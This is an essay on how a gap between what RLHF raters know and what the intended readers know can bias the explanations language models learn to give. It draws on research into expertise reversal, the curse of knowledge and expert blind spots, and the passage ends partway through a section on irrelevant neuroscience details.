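# When raters of AI explanations know more or less than the people who will read them

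## Raters, readers and what an explanation leaves out

Companies train language models, which are programs that generate text, partly on human judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and many thousands of these choices steer the model towards the kinds of answers raters prefer. Models also learn to explain things this way. But the rater who marks an explanation as better is often not the person who will need it, and the two may know very different amounts about the subject.

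Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" and two answers to it. The first is "Because of Rayleigh scattering", and it stops there. The second starts from light and air and goes roughly like this:

1. Sunlight is a mixture of colours, each with its own wavelength, and blue has a shorter wavelength than red.
2. Air consists of molecules far smaller than any of those wavelengths.
3. Particles that small scatter short wavelengths much more strongly than long ones.
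4. Blue light therefore leaves the direct beam and spreads over the whole sky, while most of the red carries straight on.
5. Someone who looks away from the sun sees the scattered light, and so sees blue.

Both answers are true. "Rayleigh scattering" is the physicist's name for what happens in step 3, so the first answer names that step and leaves out the other four. Those four are skipped steps, which the reader must supply from prior knowledge. A physicist supplies them without noticing. She can even quantify step 3. The strength of the scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of the wavelength, so air scatters blue light of 450 nanometres about six times as strongly as red light of 700 nanometres. A school-leaver who has never met the term learns only a name for what he asked about.

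The longer answer also has a gap, because its five steps don't explain why the sky is blue rather than violet, which has an even shorter wavelength. (The reasons are the make-up of sunlight and the eye's weaker response to violet.) Every explanation leaves something out, and what matters is whether a given reader can fill it in.

Suppose the physicist and the school-leaver each pick the better answer, going by what they themselves find clear and useful. Most of the longer answer is material the physicist already knows and does not need in order to follow the rest, so she may well prefer the short one. The school-leaver has every reason to choose the long one. This is supposition, and a physicist who teaches might choose differently. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) use the same question in *ELI-WHY* to make a similar point. They suggest that a high-school student might be happier to read that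 sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, and a physics graduate happier with the inverse-fourth-power law. The graduate's answer in this pair contains something the student's lacks, so it is not just a shorter version. Readers differ in the background they need and in how many steps and what vocabulary they can take, and a model has to settle on some mixture of these even when the question doesn't indicate who is asking. Joshi and colleagues call the usual result a one-size-fits-all explanation, and which readers it suits depends partly on who picked the better answers.

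### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, people rank a model's answers. If several people have judged the same answer, the developer then combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those verdicts. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

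The first step loses a good deal of information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook by Lambert, describes an early interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which a worker talks with the model and must choose between two possible replies. Workers often also mark how strongly they prefer one. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no tie. But before training the reward model, Anthropic reduced each mark to a choice of one answer over the other, and Lambert reports that others have done the same. So if a physicist prefers the one-line answer about the sky, the reward model receives the question, the two answers and her choice, but not her reason, which was that she already knew what Rayleigh scattering is. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer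 need not be good, only better than the alternative, so even if both answers are too difficult for the school-leaver, one is still recorded as preferred.

A large collection of such records is preference data. The reward model learns from it to score chosen answers above rejected ones, usually on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the standard setup, the reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, with no information about who made the choice or who will read the answer. It can therefore learn only which kinds of explanation these raters tended to choose for each kind of question, and it applies those patterns to questions that no rater saw.

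In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters prefer brief, technical answers, the model can therefore learn to explain tides, vaccines or mortgages that way. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Coyne says nearly all of the same analysis applies to these methods because they start from the same human choices. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems. From here on, "rater" means a person unless otherwise stated.

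### Audience mismatch

The rater judges explanations to produce the data, and the intended reader is the person an explanation is for. Sometimes they are the same person. Lambert describes how ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. A user who wants to know why the sky is blue is then both rater and reader for that question. Once a developer trains on the choice, it also affects answers to other people. With paid raters, the two roles are usually separate. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The concern is flattery, since people like answers that agree with them. For explanations, though, separating the roles has a drawback, because a rater working through somebody else's question doesn't need the answer.

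Audience mismatch is a difference between what the rater knows and what the intended reader knows that changes which explanation comes out better. The second half of that definition matters. Write *U*(*e*, *k*) for how well an explanation *e* serves a person with knowledge *k*. There is a mismatch over two answers *a* and *b* when

*U*(*a*, rater's knowledge) > *U*(*b*, rater's knowledge), but *U*(*a*, reader's knowledge) < *U*(*b*, reader's knowledge).

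A rater and a reader can differ widely in knowledge and still prefer the same explanation. The physicist and the school-leaver will both choose the five-step answer over a copy with its sentences in random order. Preferences can also differ when the rater knows less than the reader. A school-leaver who rates explanations meant for physicists will favour steps that the physicists could do without.

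A mismatch between what raters and readers know is easy to confuse with other problems that spoil ratings, such as fatigue. Tired raters press the wrong button, but their slips go in different directions and cancel out when there are enough raters. Using a hundred physicists instead of one would not cancel the error caused by the mismatch, because they would agree with one another, and developers often take agreement as a sign of quality. Coyne notes that measures of agreement between annotators make sense where the annotators are converging on some real standard. Physicists who all prefer the one-line answer may agree only because of what they learned at university.

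This problem is different from raters failing to spot falsehoods. Both answers about the sky are true, so a perfect fact-checker would have no ground for choosing between them. The two problems may even call for opposite remedies. Knowing more physics makes an error easier to catch, but it may also make a missing step harder to see because of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge. People who know something tend to overestimate how far others know it or can work it out. A developer who hires better-qualified raters to deal with errors could therefore make the mismatch worse.

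Taste is the hardest to separate from knowledge. Two readers with the same knowledge may differ over a chatty tone or a bulleted list. In principle, one could teach the school-leaver the physics and ask him again. If he now prefers the short answer, his earlier choice came from what he didn't know. If he still prefers the chatty one, it is a matter of taste. Preference data rarely allow this test because they record a choice at one moment, usually without a reason.

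### One step, two readers

The argument so far depends on the claim that the same step can help one reader a great deal and be useless or even harmful to another. Educational psychologists have tested this for decades. In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed experiments on teaching techniques that reduce the load on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Techniques that worked very well with inexperienced learners could lose their benefit with more experienced ones, and in some cases did harm. The usual explanation is that beginners have no organised knowledge to draw on, so a worked-out step saves them effort they can't spare. Learners who already have that knowledge must still read the step and fit it to what they know, which takes effort without helping them.

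The most recent pooled figures come from a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025). Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports its main results. The meta-analysis covered 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.505). Learners with much prior knowledge did better with low support, by somewhat less (*d* = 0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies concerned primary schools. "Support" covers many kinds of teaching help, and a written explanation is only one of them.

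*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) comes closer, with an experiment in which 93 students learned statistical data analysis from an introductory text and a computer program. The researchers randomly assigned the students to be novices or "experts", and within each group to receive explanations or none. They made the "experts" by giving them an introductory text with added examples and illustrations. The expertise reversal effect appeared on the transfer test, in which learners must apply what they have learned, but not on the retention test, in which they only have to remember it. Expertise of this kind has little to do with professional standing. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* likewise ties the effect to a learner's knowledge of the particular domain. A rater may therefore count as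 an expert on a topic after reading one good chapter about it, and even a distinguished scientist may be a novice outside their own field.

*Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara, Kintsch, Songer and Kintsch, 1996) reports the best-known experiments on written texts, which studied local and global coherence. A text has local coherence when neighbouring sentences connect easily because the writer has defined the terms, made clear what each pronoun refers to and stated the links. It has global coherence when the reader can see how everything bears on a main theme. In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, then completed free recall, written questions and a key-word sorting task. Students did better with globally coherent text and with more explanatory text. The second experiment used four versions of a text to vary local and global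 coherence independently, and also took account of what the students already knew about the topic.

The result depended on what the tests measured. McNamara and colleagues distinguished the *textbase*, a reader's memory of what the text states, from the *situation model*, the understanding a reader forms by combining the text with prior knowledge. On some measures of the situation model, readers with little prior knowledge did better with the coherent text, while readers with a lot did better with the less coherent one. The proposed reason is that knowledgeable readers understand the material better when they have to work out missing connections themselves, whereas readers without that knowledge can't fill the gaps. Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) quotes the researchers' conclusion that overly explicit writing is "not only annoying" but also keeps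 the audience from actively processing the material.

That conclusion is stronger than the later evidence allows. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, reviewed the situation-model measures in this research and found three patterns. Sometimes coherence had no effect, sometimes knowledgeable readers gained from the less coherent text while the others showed no difference, and sometimes the full reversal appeared. The 1996 paper contains both the full reversal and cases of no effect.

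Long and colleagues then ran their own test on 108 undergraduates, whose knowledge of *Star Trek* ranged from very little to a great deal. The students read plot summaries of episodes in one of two versions. One explained, for instance, that Deanna Troi is the ship's counsellor and a telepath and that she and the first officer were once lovers, while the other left such details out. The researchers then showed the students sentences and asked which ones they had read before, and whether they vividly remembered each or merely knew it. Knowledge and coherence interacted in their effect on vivid remembering, which the researchers take as a sign of the situation model. In a second experiment, they interacted again in estimates of recollection but not of familiarity. A fan already knows that Troi is a telepath, but other readers may need to be told in order to follow the scene. Long and colleagues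 warn that "low coherence" is only relative here, because even the barer summaries were easy stories.

A larger study did not find the interaction. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020), McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, tested 511 high-school students on either ecosystems or women's suffrage. They randomly assigned each student a more or less cohesive text, meaning one that made its connections more or less explicit.

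| Topic | Correct, more cohesive form | Correct, less cohesive form | Cohesion × prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems | 46.1% | 45.3% | *p* = 0.87 |
| Women's suffrage | 33.9% | 34.4% | *p* = 0.33 |

The students' prior knowledge predicted their scores well. The version of the text they read made almost no difference, though more cohesion had a small positive effect in the best-fitting model for women's suffrage. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that their edits may have missed the passages needed to answer the questions, or that guidance built into the test may have hidden an effect. Reading skill also mattered in an earlier experiment with 143 college students by O'Reilly and McNamara, two members of the same team. Among knowledgeable students, only the less skilled readers gained from the less cohesive text, while the skilled readers did better with the more cohesive one.

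This failure counts against the case at hand less than it might seem. McCarthy and colleagues changed the cohesion of their texts by adding or removing connecting words and overlap of vocabulary between sentences. In the sky example, that is like deleting the "therefore" from step 4, not the step itself. The earlier experiments also added definitions and background that the texts had left unstated, which the physicist can fill in but the school-leaver can't. So the claim that readers with little knowledge need more spelled out is still well supported. The claim that knowledgeable readers learn *less* from a fuller text has support across teaching in general but looks weak for connected prose.

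Audience mismatch can occur even if the fragile claim that extra steps harm experts is false. If the physicist merely sees no use for the steps and prefers the shorter answer, the school-leaver still loses his explanation. The argument does assume that raters judge texts by their own benefit, and the experiments offer only limited evidence for this. They measured what people learned or remembered from a text they had to read, whereas raters judge which text is better, and people may not choose the text they would learn most from.

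### Who does the rating

Early accounts of RLHF describe fairly openly how developers picked raters. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. As Coyne reports, they tested applicants on agreement with the researchers' judgements, treated agreement below 75 per cent as a "soft" reason for rejection, and scored the applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts. In the same year, Anthropic chose its crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, and it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Neither procedure did much to select for specialist knowledge, such as knowledge of physics, so the raters would have known less than a specialist reader about most specialist questions, but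 more than a child about nearly everything.

Lambert writes that the data for the most popular models now come from professional workforces, which specialised firms organise and sell by contract. A small contract may cost around half a million dollars and run for six weeks. Buyers who want data on mathematical reasoning or coding have to reserve a place weeks in advance. This wait suggests that people able to judge such answers are scarce, and it fits a widely assumed shift from a general crowd towards graduates and specialists.

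It does not establish the shift. Professional raters rate for a living, but they may not have a degree in what they rate. Lambert counts data collection among the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The uncertainty matters because the shift, if it is real, would mostly lead to raters knowing more than readers. For example, a physics graduate who rates answers to physics questions knows more than nearly everyone who will ask them.

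### Whose knowledge should count

Whether that would be a fault depends on the purpose of a rater's judgement. Coyne distinguishes three views of that purpose, which lead to quite different hiring policies.

On the first view, raters *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A good rater chooses as the designers would, and the designers may overrule a rater who disagrees with them. The designers' knowledge is therefore what counts, and if they find the one-line answer sufficient, raters ought to choose it. But designers may want explanations that suit whoever is reading. Coyne allows for this by saying that when designers want to track some outside standard, they should select raters for their ability to track it, not for their likeness to the designers.

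On the second view, raters give *evidence*. The developer should therefore prefer people with the relevant knowledge on questions of fact, and may leave others out. This seems clear for medical dosage, Coyne's example. But an explanation raises at least two questions of fact, and different people are qualified to answer them. A physicist is better placed to say whether air molecules scatter light as step 3 describes, while a school-leaver, or perhaps a teacher who has watched many school-leavers try, is better placed to say whether a school-leaver can follow from step 3 to step 4. A vendor that supplies physics graduates has supplied expertise in the subject but not expertise about the reader.

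On the third view, raters have *authority*. Their choices bind the developer, as a small legislature's would, because of whom they represent rather than what they know, so they should be a random, representative sample of the population. Such a panel would contain few physicists and many people who would welcome the five steps. It would serve the physicist worse than a panel of specialists would, but would probably serve the school-leaver better. Coyne thinks this view suits matters on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the answer, such as whether a model should take a side in a political controversy. But whether a particular reader can follow a particular explanation is a question of fact, which a majority of raters can get wrong.

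Coyne argues that "helpfulness" combines several qualities, including correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and that developers should collect judgements on separable qualities separately, with raters chosen to suit each. He does not discuss the depth of explanations specifically, but on his advice the physicist would judge whether the account of the sky is correct, and someone else would judge whether it leaves out too much. Developers commonly ask one person for a single verdict on both. In 2022, OpenAI instructed raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater given this instruction cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal standard or the community's. The instruction, as Coyne quotes it, also does not specify whom the answer should help, which makes the task harder for a rater comparing the two answers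 about the sky.

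## Why knowledgeable raters overlook missing steps

A rater who hasn't been told whom an answer should help has little to go on except how it reads, and an answer with a missing step can read perfectly well to someone who knows the subject. The rater probably fills in the step from memory, too quickly to notice, and then credits the text with clarity that came partly from their own knowledge. Psychologists have been testing parts of this account for decades, mostly by asking experts to predict how other people will do. Raters choose between two texts instead, so it is not obvious that the findings apply to them.

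### A proof with one line missing

Here is a short proof that if *n* is an odd number, then *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8.

1. Since *n* is odd, *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*.
2. Squaring gives *n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1.
3. So *n*² − 1 = 4*k*(*k* + 1).
4. Of two neighbouring whole numbers, one is always even, so *k*(*k* + 1) is even.
5. So *n*² − 1 is 4 times an even number, and therefore a multiple of 8.

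Suppose we delete line 4 and shorten line 5 to "So *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8." A mathematician and a beginner read the first three lines in much the same way, though the beginner takes longer. The mathematician has met *k*(*k* + 1) hundreds of times and knows it is even, so she goes from line 3 to the conclusion without pausing. The beginner sees a 4 and then an 8, and can't tell where the other factor of 2 came from. If he tries *n* = 7, then *k* is 3 and 4 × 3 × 4 is 48, a multiple of 8. This reassures him that the claim is true but doesn't show him why. A less careful beginner may also miss the gap and believe he has followed the proof.

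Every line of the shortened proof is true, so the mathematician won't find the problem by looking for false lines. She could find it by checking what each line follows from, as she might when marking an exam. But this is slow, and a rater who only has to pick the better of two answers has no particular reason to do it.

### Guessing what less informed people will think

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured how well people can set aside something they know. They had 51 students at the Wharton business school read investors' reports on eight real companies and predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students later read the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and had to guess the average prediction of the original 51. They earned money for accurate guesses, so they had a reason to ignore the true figure.

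They didn't manage it. Camerer and colleagues describe the error with a formula. Let *X* be the quantity to predict, *I*₀ the information that the less informed people have, and *I*₁ the same information plus whatever else the better informed know. E(*X* | *I*) is the best forecast of *X* from information *I*. When better-informed people estimate the forecast of the less informed, their estimate is

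*w* · E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) · E(*X* | *I*₀).

If *w* is 0, the guessers ignore their extra knowledge completely, and if it is 1, they assume that everybody knows what they know. Most guesses fell in between. Another 31 students guessed the average predictions without seeing the true figures. Their guesses showed no bias, so the error came from knowing the figures and not from the difficulty of guessing.

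Of the students who guessed alone, 19 were motivated only by the payment, and 13 also learned the right answer after each guess, which did not reduce their bias. In two markets of nine students each, students traded assets that paid out the average prediction of the original 51. The traders' bias was about half that of students who guessed alone, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased traders seemed to know that they were less biased and traded somewhat more often, which gave them more influence on the price. A majority vote among raters doesn't give better judges more influence, because every vote counts the same however well the rater judges the reader.

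Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, shows how a knowledgeable rater might overlook a gap. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had lowered the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. To someone who knows the 1980 result, the 30 cents looks like a clue that anyone would have picked up, but other readers see it as one detail among many. Camerer and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a finding. It resembles the mathematician's view of line 3, where the factor *k*(*k* + 1) stands out because she knows what it is for.

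The students in this experiment had learned a single number a few minutes before, whereas subject experts have spent years acquiring their knowledge. A 1999 experiment by the psychologist Pamela Hinds is closer to the experts' situation. As Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007) describe it in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, Hinds asked experts to predict how long novices would need for a complex task, and the experts consistently underestimated the time. Hinds concluded that experts' knowledge is so readily available and interconnected that they have trouble imagining someone without it. *The Cognitive Load Mistake Most Subject Matter Experts Make In Training*, a trade article from eLearning Industry, adds that people with intermediate experience made the most accurate predictions. If that summary is right, the best judge of the shortened proof might be a second-year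 student who still remembers being puzzled by similar proofs.

Experts can also underestimate what laypeople know. Wittwer and colleagues describe a study by Bromme, Rambow and Nückles (2001), in which computer experts and laypeople estimated how many laypeople knew various specialist terms. The experts gave lower estimates than the laypeople did, particularly when the researchers had led them to think of their knowledge as exclusive. For terms that most laypeople were thought to know, the experts' estimates were clearly too low. Hiring a physicist as a rater because of her physics degree may similarly remind her that her knowledge is unusual, and she might then overestimate how much explanation a reader needs.

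### Teachers, who predict beginners for a living

If practice with beginners cures experts of overlooking missing steps, teachers should be less prone to it. For *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), Nathan and Petrosino compared the mathematical education of 48 trainee secondary school teachers with their judgements of how difficult pupils would find various algebra problems.

If a plumber charges £40 for a visit plus £30 an hour and sends a bill for £130, a pupil can find the number of hours by subtracting 40 and dividing by 30, without writing 30*x* + 40 = 130. Yet trainee teachers with more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems, a belief that pupils' actual results contradicted. Nathan and Petrosino call this pattern the expert blind spot, and it held regardless of the trainees' course or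 teaching plans. The trainees seem to have assumed that pupils find the subject easiest in the order a mathematician would arrange it, which isn't quite the same as overlooking a step. A rater who shares that belief might prefer an explanation that opens with the equation and leaves the pupil to work out how it relates to the plumber's bill.

*Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* (Hellmann and Nückles, 2013) compared 34 trainee teachers, who had little teaching experience, with 13 teachers who had worked for almost 13 years on average. Everyone solved ten ninth-grade problems. Five were in the form usual in schools, and five were designed for beginners, with a worked example, step-by-step guidance, or the relevant information placed together on the page. After each problem, participants rated how difficult they had found it and estimated how many pupils in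 a mixed class of 30 would solve it. The study compared these estimates with the actual results of 54 pupils.

| | Usual form | Beginners' form |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that pupils solved | 44.1% | 51.1% |
| Trainees' error | 15.9 points too high | 7.2 points too high |
| Experienced teachers' error | 5.6 points too high | 0.6 points too low |

The trainees clearly overestimated the pupils on both kinds of problem. The experienced teachers' errors were small enough to be due to chance, and Hellmann and Nückles suggest that teaching had corrected their bias. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference in overestimation between trainees and experienced teachers was not itself statistically significant, and a moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample of 13. *Perceived difficulty of a mathematical task*, a qualitative study using two tasks from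 Italy's national tests, also reports that trainee and serving teachers judge difficulty differently, especially for open-ended as opposed to structured tasks.

In Hellmann and Nückles's study, both groups' estimates for the pupils followed their own sense of difficulty more closely than they followed the pupils' actual results. This was true even of teachers whose average estimate was about right. The finding is good evidence for a central part of the account above, that people treat their own ease with something as a sign of how easy it is for others.

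### Predicting where readers will stumble

Raters' work is more like finding the weak points of a text than guessing pupils' marks. In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), De Jong and Lentz asked fifteen technical writers to point out the problems readers would have with a public information brochure, and tested the brochure on thirty people from its intended audience. The writers predicted only a small proportion of the problems the readers reported, named many that the readers did not, and agreed very little with one another.

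Elling and Lentz report in *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model* that individual experts predicted no more than 15 per cent of the readers' problems, both in the 1996 study and in one that Lentz and De Jong published in 1997. Over 70 per cent of the predictions were made by only one expert. But in the 1997 study, two groups of ten experts found between 60 and 70 per cent of the more serious problems when the researchers pooled their answers.

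Other researchers have reported much higher hit rates of 80 per cent, 63 to 88 per cent and, in one study, 100 per cent. Elling and Lentz give reasons to be wary of these figures. Some of the experts used a checklist, and some of the scores are for whole groups rather than individuals. One researcher counted a hit whenever an expert underlined a passage that troubled readers, even if the expert objected to something else in it. By that rule, an expert who underlined line 5 of the shortened proof because of its punctuation would be counted as having found the missing step.

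Elling and Lentz then tested the fifteen-point checklist behind the figures of 63 to 88 per cent. It covers matters such as whether a text gives enough information and whether its parts connect. Ten communication specialists, all advanced students or recent graduates, learned to use it and reviewed a Dutch tax brochure for young people starting their first job. Readers' comments on the brochure had been collected by two methods. Together, the specialists found 16 of the 130 problems raised under one method (12 per cent) and 39 of the 206 raised under the other (19 per cent). They found 40 per cent of the 20 problems raised under both. They did not match the earlier results with the checklist, and they did no better than the unaided groups of 1997.

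Under the first method, 49 per cent of the problems readers named concerned whether the brochure gave enough information, compared with 27 per cent of those specialists named. This would fit the idea that experts notice awkward wording more readily than missing content, but the readers' share was only 30 per cent under the other method, so the difference may have more to do with how researchers ask readers for comments.

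These results are weaker evidence for the curse of knowledge than they first appear. The experts knew about writing, and nothing suggests that they knew much more about tax than an ordinary educated adult. Their low scores show that readers' difficulties are hard to foresee even without too much subject knowledge. Their errors also followed a different pattern. Mathematicians who all fill the same gap from memory should all miss the same problem, but the writing experts each noticed different things, so pooling their findings worked because it kept every problem that anyone had found. If a developer instead combines ten raters' preferences by majority, nine may outvote the one who sees that line 4 is missing.

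### What a wrong idea of the reader costs

Wittwer and colleagues studied what happens to readers when an expert misjudges their knowledge. They paired 45 computer science students with 45 psychology or humanities students who knew a moderate amount about computers. Each layperson sent an expert six set questions, such as what an FTP server is or why a browser needs a proxy server, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. The expert saw a display that rated the layperson's knowledge on six-point scales. The ratings were accurate for a third of the pairs, and the researchers had shifted them two points up or down for the rest.

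| Average per pair | Accurate display | Knowledge overstated | Knowledge understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms in the expert's answers | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Layperson's gain, out of 18 | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| Follow-up questions | 1.40 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Questions about something not understood | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |

Laypeople learned about a quarter less when the expert thought they knew more or less than they did. Those whose knowledge the display had overstated asked more than twice as many questions as those with an accurate display, mostly about words or statements they hadn't understood, but still learned less. The size of the loss is uncertain because each condition had 15 pairs (*p* = 0.03 for the comparison of accurate with false displays).

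The explanations were almost the same length in all three conditions, at 110 to 113 words each. Experts who thought they were writing to a knowledgeable person replaced basic statements with advanced ones, for example by defining FTP as a protocol based on TCP/IP, which doesn't help a reader who has never heard of TCP/IP. An explanation with skipped steps can therefore be as long as one without them, and a rater who looks for the more thorough answer won't necessarily choose the one with fewer gaps.

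The experiment doesn't show how often experts misjudge laypeople when nobody misleads them. Wittwer and colleagues cite earlier studies on this question, which again suggest that experts can both overestimate and underestimate what laypeople know. In one, experts wrote more advanced and less concrete instructions for laypeople than people with less expertise did, and laypeople had more trouble with them. In another, computer help desk staff kept repeating things that the person they were helping had already understood. Neither result necessarily means that the experts misjudged what the other person knew, since some experts write poorly or are short of time.

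### Choosing with both versions in view

All of these people were predicting or explaining, whereas a rater who produces preference data compares two finished answers. This could make a large difference. The mathematician may not notice that line 4 is missing when she reads the shortened proof alone. If the full proof is next to it, she can see the line and may realise that a beginner would be stuck without it.

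The formula of Camerer and colleagues gives a rough idea of what to expect, though they devised it for a different purpose. Suppose that 80 per cent of beginners can follow the full proof and 40 per cent the shortened one. The mathematician follows both, and when she estimates how beginners will do, she gives her own understanding a weight, *w*, of 0.5. She will estimate that 90 per cent can follow the full proof (half of 100 plus half of 80) and 70 per cent the shortened one. She still ranks the full proof first, as she would for any *w* below 1, but the difference shrinks in proportion to 1 − *w*, here from 40 points to 20. On this model, the curse of knowledge alone does not reverse a preference, but it makes the benefit of the missing line look smaller, so a liking for brevity can more easily outweigh it. A rater who judges only by what is clear to her has a *w* of 1, so she finds the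 two proofs equally clear and sees line 4 only as extra reading.

The teachers in Hellmann and Nückles's study did worse than the formula predicts. They had worked through problems in both forms, and each problem in the usual form had a close counterpart in the beginners' form elsewhere in the booklet. The pupils did 7 points better with the beginners' form, but the trainees expected them to do nearly 2 points worse, and the experienced teachers expected almost no difference. Seeing both forms evidently didn't alert the teachers to the value of the guidance. Hellmann and Nückles connect this with the expertise reversal effect, since the trainees had found the guided problems slightly harder themselves. However, the teachers judged the problems one at a time. Comparing two versions of the same problem side by side and choosing which would suit a pupil better might have drawn more attention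 to the difference.

Direct comparison does change judgements in other fields. *Expertise and bias* describes an experiment with baseball cards by the economist John List. Non-experts who saw the bundles separately valued a bundle of 10 cards more highly than one with the same 10 cards and three inferior ones. When they saw the bundles side by side, they preferred the larger one. Professional dealers did not reverse their preference. The comparison presumably showed the non-experts that the larger bundle contained all the cards in the smaller one and more.

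A rater who sees the two proofs side by side can easily tell that one has an extra line. But while an extra card is worth something to a collector even in poor condition, an extra line may strike a mathematician as stating the obvious. To choose well, she also has to recognize that the reader needs the line, and the comparison doesn't directly help her do that. It may even count against the full proof, because a line she would otherwise have read without objection now stands out as the only thing making that proof longer.

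Two answers from a language model usually differ by more than a single line. They may start from different places and use different examples, so that a gap in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Sometimes both leave out the same step, and comparing them doesn't reveal that it is missing.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could remove one step from each of a set of explanations, ask experts to rate some versions alone and compare others in pairs, and then test how well beginners understood each version. If experts rated the shortened versions highly alone but rejected them in pairs, then pairwise comparison, the usual way of collecting preferences, would already give readers some protection. If experts preferred the shortened versions in pairs too, and beginners learned less from them, the preference data would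 favor explanations that skip steps beginners need.

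## Why raters reward material the reader does not need

Raters can also push explanations towards saying too much. Padding is material that tells the intended reader nothing new and isn't needed to follow the rest. A rater may reward it because she needs it herself, because she knows it so well that it reads easily, or because she mistakes a technical detail for part of the explanation. The preference data look the same in each case, since they record only that she chose the fuller answer, but the padding harms different readers.

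### One paragraph, two investors

Take the question "Why do bond prices fall when interest rates rise?" and an answer in two paragraphs:

> A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Whoever holds it receives a fixed payment every year, say £50, and gets £1,000 back at the end. Suppose new bonds start to pay £60 a year. Nobody will give £1,000 for an old bond that pays £50, so its price falls until the two are equally good value. With one year left, that price is about £991.

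A reader who has only ever had a savings account needs the first paragraph. He is used to seeing the interest on his account change, and unless he learns that a bond's payment is fixed, he has no reason to expect the price to move instead. A bond trader already knows this, so for her the answer starts at "Suppose". Nobody could tell from the wording alone whether the first paragraph is background or padding, because the same 29 words are background for him and padding for her.

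Adding the sentence "This is an example of interest-rate risk" would tell the trader nothing new, because he already knows the term. The saver would learn the term but not why prices fall, so as an answer to his question, the sentence is padding too.

### Raters who need the background

If the saver rates answers meant for traders, he compares an answer he can follow with one that starts at "Suppose", and he concludes that the fuller one explains better. Closer attention would not change his rating, because the fuller answer is the better explanation for him.

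The extra material leaves the trader worse off, though probably not by much in any one answer. The evidence that fuller texts make knowledgeable readers learn less looked weak for connected prose, so she mainly loses time looking for the sentence she wanted. That time adds up if a model starts every answer about bonds by defining a bond. This account is an inference from the experiments on learning, in which participants did not have to choose between texts.

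### Familiar material is easy to read and check

When the trader does the rating, she reads the definition of a bond easily and can confirm every word from memory. If she treats that ease as a sign of a clear and reliable answer, she will favour answers full of things she already knows over answers that make her think. Other traders lose most, because they get the same familiar material and may miss a harder point that would have taught them something. Instructions to reward truthful answers may encourage this preference, because a rater who follows them will find no fault in a definition she knows is right, while an unfamiliar claim takes time to check and could be false.

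Psychologists call this kind of ease *processing fluency*, and much of their work on it concerns judgements of truth. In the *illusory truth effect*, people rate a statement they have seen or heard before as more likely to be true than a comparable new one. The usual explanation is that repetition makes the statement easier to take in. In some experiments that varied the print, people also judged statements in a clearly legible colour truer than statements in a faint one.

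Judging explanations is very different from the task in the fluency experiments. The participants mostly judged single statements, often trivia they couldn't check, while the trader judges connected text on a subject she knows well. Her knowledge might also lead her to rate familiar material lower. The physicist who saw no use for the extra steps in the account of the blue sky would have found those steps easy to read too. Ease may raise the rating of familiar material while boredom lowers it, and the fluency experiments don't show which effect is larger.

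Another claim about fluency, that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully, has not held up. Collins reports in *The study that just won't die* that the original study had 40 participants, and that the effect disappeared when researchers combined it with later work, including replications in 13 laboratories, for a total of 7,365 people. This doesn't affect the link between ease and judged truth, but it suggests that a developer won't get more careful ratings simply by making answers harder to read.

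### Irrelevant science

There is much more evidence about technical additions, and most of it concerns neuroscience. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some of each kind also included information about the brain that was irrelevant to their logic.

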